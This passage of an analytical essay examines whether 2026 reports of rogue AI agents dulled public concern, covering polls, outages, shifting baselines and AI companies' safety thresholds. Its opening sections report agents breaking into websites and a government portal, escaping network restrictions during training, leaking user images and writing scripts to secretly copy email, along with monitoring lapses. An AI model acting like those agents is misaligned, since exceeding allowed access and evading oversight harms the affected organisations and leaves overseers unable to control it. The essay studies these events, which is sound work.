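OpenAI published its investigation on 26 August. About a week later, Reuters reported that the company's agents had also hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

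On 23 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the United Nations that OpenAI's agents had entered an Australian government portal containing health data. The intrusion happened on 18 June, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. An agent looking for information about public spending on medicines opened private files as well as public ones. Australian authorities said it had not obtained anyone's personal data and that the portal does not handle medical records or individual payments. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August and informed the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

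Two days after Albanese spoke, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. It would not say when this had happened or whether the images showed real people, according to Știrile ProTV's *53 de imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT, divulgate de agenții OpenAI*. The company also confirmed that agents had accessed websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Commerce, and it was investigating an attempt to get into the Department of Education's site.

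That same week OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The immediate reason was an incident on 20 September that had no known victim. An agent in a training run was trying to work out who had written a blog post, and it reached an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its network access.

The disclosures continued in the autumn but became less dramatic. In early October OpenAI said it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, which would take months (both figures are from Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*). AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that on 20 October agents in an experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Trajectory said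 the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI could not confirm. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them.

### What the growing numbers count

The public learned of these incidents out of order. The Australian intrusion came before the one at Hugging Face, but it took 97 days to become public. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a surge in late September, partly because OpenAI searched its old records, so the surge would be weak evidence that agents were misbehaving more often.

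The published totals are even harder to compare. Știrile ProTV reports that in mid-September a person briefed on the matter estimated that OpenAI had found about two dozen incidents in which its agents acted in unwanted ways. On 26 September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on unnamed sources, put the number of episodes under investigation by OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and outside researchers in the tens of thousands. A reader who saw both figures might have thought that the problem had grown about a thousandfold in two weeks.

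But the larger figure covers two companies and a much wider range of behaviour. It includes failed as well as successful attempts to get around restrictions, and some of the episodes come from tests in which the companies deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused real-world harm. Anthropic's documentation for its Opus 5.5 model, for instance, gives a rate of 1.5 per cent for attempts to escape a sandbox, a closed testing environment, in experiments where the model could not solve the task without escaping. Mills points out that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a small percentage can produce tens of thousands of episodes. A 4 per cent rate across 500,000 runs, for example, would produce 20,000.

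The figure of more than 100 organisations also counts something different, the organisations that OpenAI warned. SGGP's *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức* notes that a warning did not necessarily mean that anyone had broken into the recipient's systems. It also mentions a failed attempt by AI agents on a Canadian government website.

A large total can make readers take a problem more seriously than any single story could, as the running count of invented court citations does, but it can also make single incidents seem too small to mention. In *AI*, a newsletter post published two days after the Axios report, Parekh (2026) wrote that these had been one-off stories a few months earlier and that now "they feel like a flood". The change alarmed him, but people faced with so many incidents do not usually keep track of each one.

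### Coverage and searches

If the break-ins were becoming background noise, each new one should draw less coverage, fewer searches and a weaker official response than a similar one before it, and public concern should level off or fall. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in was the most severe incident OpenAI had seen, and reporters who wrote less about 53 leaked images may have judged that the images mattered less. Evidence of normalization would have to come from incidents that did about the same damage, but the damage from most of these is either slight or unknown.

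Nobody appears to have published a count of articles per incident, but scattered evidence suggests that editors had not lost interest by November. Hindustan Times covered the harmful email scripts, although the agent never used them and nobody lost anything. In July that story would have seemed trivial beside the news from Hugging Face. The experiments of Levari and colleagues might lead one to expect journalists to drop borderline cases as serious ones multiplied. Still, the coverage is a weak sign of continued attention, because OpenAI chose to publish the episode and the newspaper mentioned it in an article about a much larger subject.

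Searches would be a useful second measure, because a person who looks for news about an incident has not tuned it out. No one seems to have analyzed searches for these incidents, and doing so would be hard. Programmers look up Hugging Face every day to download models, and companies also use "AI agent" as a name for their products, so a rise in searches for either term could come from customers as easily as from worried citizens.

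### What companies and governments did

OpenAI's response did not weaken over the first two months. By Parekh's count, the September pause in training was the company's second since July, and it followed an incident far less harmful than the one at Hugging Face. A spokesperson told Axios that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had "additional safeguards and alignment improvements in place". The company also decided not to put the model involved back into training and added two independent controls, either of which should alone block the same route.

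The company stopped its most valuable work over the escape, which suggests that it had not accepted such escapes as normal. But a pause can also reassure regulators and customers, so it doesn't show exactly how seriously the staff took the danger. The company handled the alert less well. Its monitoring system detected the agent about 15 minutes after it reached the chatbot, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but the run continued until about two and a half hours had passed.

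Mediafax also reports that when an agent did not get the information it was looking for, OpenAI sometimes concluded that the agent had failed to reach the outside, even though it had sent requests to external services. This finding comes closer to the normalization of deviance at NASA, and the error is much the same as the one Dillon and Tinsley found in their experiments on near misses. The company may therefore have recorded some successful escapes as unsuccessful.

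Governments' responses differed widely. Albanese called for global coordination on regulating AI. US President Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax and ruled out regulation, according to Știrile ProTV. Fifteen state attorneys general had already demanded answers from OpenAI about Hugging Face. The House of Representatives was in recess until November, so Congress was unlikely to act quickly.

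None of this shows a government becoming less responsive as incidents accumulated. Australia's government spoke publicly about an intrusion that had exposed no personal data, partly because the portal was its own. Trump's dismissal is not evidence of habituation either, because people can habituate only to something they once reacted to. In September, a scientific panel set up by the United Nations presented its first report on AI risks. The report described loss of control as a practical threshold, the point at which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

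### What the polls measured

Polls are the best available evidence on public concern, but few pollsters asked the same question before and after July. The longest series comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked Americans whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) gives the results for April 2025 and March 2026, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the result for September. Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos have asked about AI's effect on society since March 2026, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports their September findings. Two other polls asked about the speed of AI development. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports the one YouGov conducted for The Economist, and Scripps News'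 *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports the one by AP-NORC.

| View | Before the Hugging Face break-in | After it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025; 55% in March 2026 | 53% in a poll published on 30 September |
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | Below 39% from March 2026 | 36% in August; 39% in the four days to 20 September |
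| AI is developing too fast (two different pollsters) | 71% in May 2026 (Economist/YouGov) | 64% in October 2026 (AP-NORC) |

In the Quinnipiac series, the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points in the year before the break-ins, then fell by two points over a period that included all the summer's incidents. Quinnipiac called the September figure little changed. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans became less favourable towards AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes, and that young adults had become noticeably more sceptical. The large shift in opinion therefore seems to have begun before the public knew about rogue agents at Hugging Face.

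The Reuters/Ipsos figures point the other way, but only just. The September poll questioned 1,277 adults and had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about as precise, the margin for the difference between the two is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

so a rise of 3 points could easily be chance. The September figure was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking, which makes a real increase somewhat more likely, but the series was only six months old. The fall from 71 to 64 per cent in the last row of the table deserves even less weight, because the two pollsters used different samples and may have worded the question differently.

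YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, supports the view that concern was growing. Fifty-three per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The results may differ from Quinnipiac's because the questions were different. A person can read about an agent breaking into a government website, conclude that AI is dangerous for the country, and still expect it to help her write a difficult letter. Quinnipiac's question about daily life would not measure that change of mind.

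Quinnipiac found that 38 per cent of respondents were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This is a high level of concern, but a single poll cannot show whether it was rising or falling. Asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents doing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar result from a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most respondents feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but more feared that people would use them to harm others. Americans were thus more worried about human misuse of AI than about the kind of incident that filled the news that summer.

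### Concern and acceptance

Questions about policy come closer to measuring acceptance, and the answers show that people had not accepted AI companies' behaviour, whatever they had come to expect. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought slowing down would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad.

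In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 per cent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News reports that very few respondents in its own poll wanted to stop AI completely. The two results are compatible, because halting development until a safety check is much less drastic than giving up the technology, and the CBS respondents also thought the United States had to keep up with China. Supporting a policy in a poll takes less commitment than voting or cancelling a subscription, so it is weaker evidence of how far people would go.

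### Other reasons for people to worry

Even a clear increase in concern after July would be hard to attribute to the break-ins, because the public was also hearing other warnings about AI. In mid-September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay warning that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. An Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over the danger of human extinction, and a colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. They may have been reacting to the warnings more than to the break-ins.

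One can't simply subtract the effect of the warnings, however. According to Mills, the Hugging Face incident and those that followed led the executives to call for a slowdown. If a break-in alarms an executive who then alarms the public, the break-in has affected the public indirectly. The polls cannot show whether the events alone would have alarmed people.

Worry about jobs is the oldest of the competing explanations. In February, five months before the break-in, YouGov (2026) found that most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and that 58 per cent had little or no trust in AI. In the September CBS poll, people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other respects. Someone who fears for her job may tell a pollster that AI harms society without thinking of the agents.

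The midterm elections on 3 November added to the difficulty. The data centres that run AI had angered people who lived near them, and The Straits Times describes the pressure this put on politicians before the vote. Voters who heard candidates attack data centres all autumn had a local reason to dislike AI. The campaign may also have split opinion on AI along party lines. YouGov found a 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether the risks were very serious, but the CBS pollsters found the same week that views on AI did not closely follow partisanship.

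### People who stopped being surprised

Reports of numbness come mostly from people who read about AI every day. Soon after the Hugging Face break-in, some said it would have sounded wild a couple of years earlier but now felt like one more headline. Their explanation was that everyone in the field already knew that AI models sometimes cheat on tests and were getting better at hacking, so a model that hacked a company to cheat on a test was surprising mainly in its scale. By October, commentators were wondering whether a week with several new hacks now counted as quiet.

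This is good evidence that expectations changed, at least among a small and unusual group. Many of the same people kept writing about the incidents and arguing for stronger safeguards, so it is poor evidence of acceptance. Their calm may also be reasonable, since someone who already thinks agents are likely to break out of tests learns little from another escape.

Albanese likewise expected the harm but still objected to it. When he learned that OpenAI's agents had also accessed US government websites, he said this was unsurprising after what had happened in Australia and repeated his call for international regulation.

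Silence can also come from distrust. Hindustan Times calls the companies' repeated appeals for a slower pace "Silicon Valley theatre" and complains that they never seem to follow through. This is unfair given OpenAI's pauses, but it is probably a common impression. Seventy-four per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who think these leaders' warnings are a form of advertising may stop paying attention without feeling any calmer about the technology.

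People inside the industry also disagreed. Some at OpenAI saw the Hugging Face incident as a one-off that arose from an unusual test of an unreleased model, and expected later incidents to be less severe. Other executives and safety researchers told Mills that they had limited confidence that the companies could prevent all such behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell took the second view at a conference in November, where he called the incidents "significant loss of control events" and said that they could easily occur in financial markets.

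### The grounded flights of November

On Friday 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, halted almost all departures nationwide. More than 18,000 flights were delayed or cancelled over the next three days, affecting about 1.5 million passengers, according to The Daily Beast's *New Theory Emerges After Flight Disaster Goon’s Outage Chaos*. Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines also had technical failures within days.

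Three days before the halt, the FAA had introduced an AI system called SMART across the country to help its specialists manage air traffic. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*, the timing led to widespread speculation that AI was responsible. The following Monday, Secretary of Homeland Security Markwayne Mullin said on Fox News that an unnamed man in the tech industry had blamed "SI", short for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. "That kind of makes sense to me," Mullin added, as quoted in The New Republic's *Markwayne Mullin’s Strategy for FAA Mess Is to Push Wild Theories*. On the day of the halt, he had said there was no indication that the new AI system was involved.

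The evidence points to ordinary equipment. A day after Mullin's interview, the FAA switched off its new routers, which direct network traffic, and went back to equipment about 25 years old (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Mullin floated superintelligence. The FAA is blaming the hardware*). On 30 November the contractor L3Harris attributed the failure to an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent cable upgrade. L3Harris had an interest in the matter, because the Transportation Secretary had accused it of incompetence. An airline consultant quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Demands More Money to Fix Flight Issues* also found it implausible that a single router could take down a national network. But these doubts are not evidence that AI caused the failure. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a problem with network capacity.

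Senator Mark Warner offered a more careful version of the suspicion that AI caused the outages. He said that AI now finds security flaws so quickly that companies and agencies have to repair many systems at once, which strains equipment never built for that pace. AI could plausibly cause outages this way without any agent attacking anything, but nobody has shown that these outages happened that way.

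The public was certainly not indifferent. The Straits Times' *Tech paranoia intensifies in US after outages roil public trust* reports that people rushed to buy non-perishable food, water and batteries, and that the retailer Costco had sold most of its expensive generators online by 15 November. In a poll of 20–23 November, two-thirds of Americans thought major outages had been more frequent than usual, and 65 per cent were worried about large cyberattacks (YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026)). Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* found that 46 per cent of voters thought the glitches were no coincidence. These polls measured suspicion and worry about outages and attacks in general, not how many people blamed AI.

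The November alarm may partly reflect sensitization, with months of news about rogue agents making people quick to see another one. A person who had read about Hugging Face had some reason to wonder about an AI system launched three days before a national breakdown, and House Democrats had asked to audit that system a month earlier. But people who cannot fly home or reach their bank account would be anxious in any year, and nobody measured whether those who had followed the agent incidents were more inclined to blame AI.

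The flight disruption also suggests why the agent incidents might not hold public attention even if nobody had become numb to them. The halt directly affected about 1.5 million people. The intrusion at Hugging Face took place on servers that most people have never heard of, and the one in Australia exposed no one's medical records. People may react strongly to disruption in their own lives and mildly to news of a break-in on someone else's computer, whether it is the first or the tenth. Showing that a mild reaction reflects normalization would require evidence that the reaction was once stronger.

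### Five months against two to eight years

Less than five months passed between the Hugging Face break-in and the start of December. Under the rule that Moore and colleagues derived from tweets about the weather, the baseline for 2026 runs from 2018 to 2024, when nothing like these break-ins had become public. If people judged AI incidents the same way, the 2026 incidents would not enter their baseline until 2028 and would stay in it until 2034.

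Steady concern in the autumn of 2026 is therefore not evidence that people's baselines will stay the same, because the weather rule would predict it whether or not people eventually come to regard such incidents as normal. If concern had fallen steeply by December, the explanation would have had to be a faster process, such as habituation or fatigue with the news. The moral repetition effect appears within about two weeks, but it is too small for most opinion polls to detect.

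Baselines may also shift much faster for AI than the rule for weather implies. Winter comes once a year, but people who work with AI see new models every few weeks and may compare an incident with last month's rather than with anything from 2024. The writers who stopped being surprised so soon after July may have had such a recent baseline. A passenger stranded in November had perhaps read two or three stories about rogue agents all year, too few to form much of a baseline.

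## Ways of holding the baseline still

An institution can write down the baseline it compares the present with, and it can decide in advance what it will do when a measurement reaches a certain level. Neither method relies on people's memories, or on their staying surprised by a recurring harm, which nobody can do by choice. However, people can still change what they wrote down.

### Normals that move every ten years

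Climate scientists usually measure global warming against the average temperature of 1850–1900, which stands in for the pre-industrial climate. That reference period is fixed, so the measured warming grows for as long as the planet warms. The "normal" in a weather forecast, by contrast, is a 30-year average that meteorological agencies recalculate every decade. The normals for 1991–2020, for example, replaced those for 1981–2010. Each update drops the ten oldest years, which in a warming climate are usually the coolest.

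Suppose a place warms steadily by 0.02 °C a year and its weather service adopts each new normal immediately. A 30-year average matches the climate at the middle of its period, so the 1991–2020 normal matches the climate at the end of 2005. The table shows how far above normal an average year would appear. The last column uses the baseline of two to eight years that Moore and colleagues derived from tweets, and weights each year equally.

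| Year | Above a fixed 1991–2020 average (°C) | Above the current official normal (°C) | Above the two-to-eight-year baseline (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 2031 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 2040 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 2041 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 2050 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

The place is warmer in 2031 than in 2030 but appears closer to normal, because an update has raised the normal by 0.2 °C. A forecaster in 2050 who reports a year 0.49 °C above normal will be correct, but her figure will leave out the 0.4 °C that two updates have added to the normal. The official normal is therefore also a shifting baseline, though it shifts more slowly than the one people seem to use themselves.

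Weather agencies let their climate normals shift so that they stay useful for planning. A farmer choosing a crop needs to know what next year will probably be like, and an average from the nineteenth century would mislead him. Some meteorologists think even a 30-year average is now too long for this purpose, and have proposed normals that follow the trend more closely. Because a moving normal is a poor guide to long-term change, the World Meteorological Organization also keeps 1961–1990 as a fixed reference.

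A fixed baseline period can still be a poor choice. Scientists measure warming from 1850–1900 largely because earlier thermometer records are too sparse for a global estimate, although factories had already been burning coal for decades. An arbitrary choice does limited damage with temperature, because a different starting period changes the total warming but not the later trend. The choice matters more in fisheries, where a law requiring managers to restore a stock to its level in a certain year also determines how many fish are enough. A fixed target can also become impossible to reach, for instance if the water becomes too warm for the species.

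Publishing a fixed reference also doesn't make people use it. The Americans whose tweets Moore and colleagues collected could look up decades of temperature records, but they still commented on the weather as if only the last few years counted.

### The lake that stopped freezing

People may notice a long record more if it shows something they can picture. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, written by researchers who tested this idea, traces it partly to Princeton, New Jersey, where Grace Liu was an undergraduate. She learned from long-term residents and newspaper archives that skating on the local lake had declined sharply over the past century. People missed the ice, even though the town had no dramatic floods or fires.

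In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues compared two ways of showing the same trend. They recruited 799 Americans online and kept 766 after excluding those who failed an attention check or looked at the graph for less than two seconds. Everyone read about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and skating on the lake. One group then saw a graph of its average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made 18 pairs of graphs, matching the strength of the trend over time within each pair.

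Participants rated from 1 to 10 how much climate change had affected the town, how much its temperature had changed, and how much the frequency of freezing had changed. In a later experiment, 235 people did the same with records from five real lakes.

| Average rating | Fictional town, temperature graph | Fictional town, lake graph | Real lakes, temperature graph | Real lakes, lake graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
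| Impact of climate change | 6.6 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Change in temperature | 6.6 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Change in freezing | 6.4 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 8.0 |

The difference in perceived impact is about 0.4 standard deviations for the fictional town and 0.5 for the real lakes. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a person who saw the Townsville lake graph would give a higher rating than one who saw the temperature graph about 61 per cent of the time. The oddest result, in the second row, is that people who saw no temperatures thought the temperature had changed more than people who had just looked at the temperature graph did.

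The result seems solid. Liu and colleagues registered the first experiment in advance and repeated it with 440 people. They also added a trend line to the temperature graph in case people had missed the rise, but people still rated the impact higher when they saw the lake graph.

### A sudden change that wasn't there

Liu and colleagues think the lake graph works partly by creating an illusion. The chance of freezing fell gradually in their data, but a viewer sees a row of frozen winters, a mixed stretch and then a row of unfrozen ones, and may conclude that something changed abruptly. In an experiment with 392 people, 73 per cent of those who saw a lake graph reported a point of marked change, against 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures. The lake-graph group also agreed more closely on when the change had happened.

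To explain the illusion, the researchers built a statistical model that looks for a sudden change in a series. It applies Bayes' rule to every year i:

P(change at i | data) ∝ P(data | change at i) × P(change at i)

The model starts by treating every year as equally likely to be the year of the change. For each year, it then calculates how well the data fit a different chance of freezing, or a different average temperature, before and after that year. With lake records, the probability was concentrated around a few years. With temperatures it was spread more evenly, because winters vary so much that a slow rise could fit within ordinary variation. When the researchers set the assumed variation much lower, the model showed sharper breaks in the temperatures too.

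The model allows only for sudden changes, so a gradual trend was never a possible result. It explains why someone looking for a sudden change would be more confident about where it occurred in the lake record, but not why people look for one. The illusion probably doesn't fully explain the difference in impact ratings either, because among people who reported a sudden change, those with the lake graph still gave higher ratings than those with the temperature graph (7.95 against 7.21).

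Unlike a temperature, a frozen lake also means people can skate. In a further experiment with 200 people, Liu and colleagues relabelled the same yes-or-no data as winters above or below 29 °F (about −2 °C). The temperature labels affected people's ratings of the impact when the trend was unclear, but when it was clear, people gave similar ratings with the lake and temperature labels.

### Does the format mislead?

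Grist notes that both graphs represent the same amount of warming. "We are not hoodwinking people," Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told the outlet. The published study, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), recommends the approach as one that maintains scientific accuracy. The Daily Climate's *New study finds simple visuals can cut through climate change apathy* acknowledges that such graphs may sacrifice some of the data's complexity.

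Every point on the lake graph is accurate, but the researchers report that many viewers believed in a sudden change that had not occurred. It is impossible to say whether those viewers also overestimated the harm, because no rating from 1 to 10 is correct for Townsville. The temperature group may have underestimated it. A newspaper could reduce the risk of misleading readers by printing both graphs.

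A yes-or-no record can also hide change. If a lake in the far north froze every winter for eighty years while its winters warmed by three degrees, the graph would show no change. The format is informative only where conditions cross the freezing threshold during the period shown, and Liu and colleagues chose their five real lakes because those had the strongest trends in freezing. The format also needs a long, fixed baseline, because a graph covering only twenty years without a freeze would look stable.

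Participants saw eighty years of data in about two minutes, whereas people live through winters one at a time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether people would be slower to get used to a lake that had stopped freezing than to a warmer town. Their experiments show how to make a past change more visible, but nobody has tested whether the effect lasts through repeated viewing.

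### Deciding before the event

A baseline shows how much a harm has changed, but not what to do about it. A threshold written down beforehand links a measurement to a response. If a council closes a riverside road whenever the water reaches two metres, it closes the road for the tenth flood just as it did for the first, whether or not drivers still find floods remarkable.

Anthropic applied this idea to AI in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make dangerous weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

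In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says the rules pushed it to develop filters against requests related to chemical and biological weapons. It activated the stricter safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025.

That announcement, on 24 February 2026, also ended the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a "binary trigger" and the new system as a set of more flexible responses. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its public goals are not binding, but it must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

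Anthropic's first reason was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and that one company could not provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". According to Semafor, an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

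The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. In October the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the policy's rewrite in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic. Amodei answered, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by listing costly things the company had done for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological requests aggressively. Those costs are real and are evidence of the company's intentions, but Calvin's complaint was about what the company had bound itself to do.

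*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This is a fair answer to the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means that the thresholds were never a very firm baseline, since the company could rewrite them under competitive pressure, when they would have been most inconvenient to keep.

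### Five versions in five months

The February rewrite was the largest of many changes. Anthropic (2026) records in its public revision log that it completed a round of safety tests in 2024 three days after the three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Other changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, gained the power to approve outside reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months.

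Anthropic missed a deadline and then lengthened it, which looks a little like NASA's acceptance of O-ring damage. But Anthropic published the lapse and its reason for the change, and did not argue that the late tests were safe because nothing had gone wrong. Outsiders can use its log to trace how the standard has moved, which the public could not do with the shuttle. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also began revising its framework in August, after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for hacking ability.

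### A threshold met by expectation

One of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A company can meet it if AI contributes substantially to a doubling in the pace of progress, and a doubling requires a baseline. Version 3.0 of the policy described the doubling as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, and with the pace it would now expect without such help. That expected pace cannot go out of date as a fixed period can, but Anthropic has to estimate it because nobody can observe it.

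The estimates were close to the threshold. In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had seen the unredacted report, calculated from the company's figures that the factor was 1.97. It thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view. A fixed threshold helps little when the measurement is this uncertain, because a small change in method moves the result across it.

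On 10 November Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner defends using expectations because, by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already over. Anthropic admitted in an earlier filing that it had noticed one such acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts, which the company has largely kept private.

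Meeting the threshold did not trigger a predetermined response. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications". The policy includes plans for this stage, such as recording all critical development work and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In the same post he recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, a step he called proactive. These delays may be sensible, but the company chose their length after the threshold was met, when competition and its own sense of urgency could influence the decision.

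### From a visible change to a changed policy

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. In February it acknowledged that this had mostly not happened, and said its own uncertainty about whether models had crossed the threshold had weakened the case for action. The format of its policy did influence others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union began requiring developers to publish one, but that requirement does not oblige developers to keep any particular threshold.

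There is no evidence on whether the graphs affect policy. Liu and colleagues measured how serious people thought a change was, not whether they would vote or pay to stop it, and they describe the step to concrete action as future work. No one appears to have compared similar towns or agencies with and without a fixed baseline or written threshold to see which acted sooner on a recurring harm.
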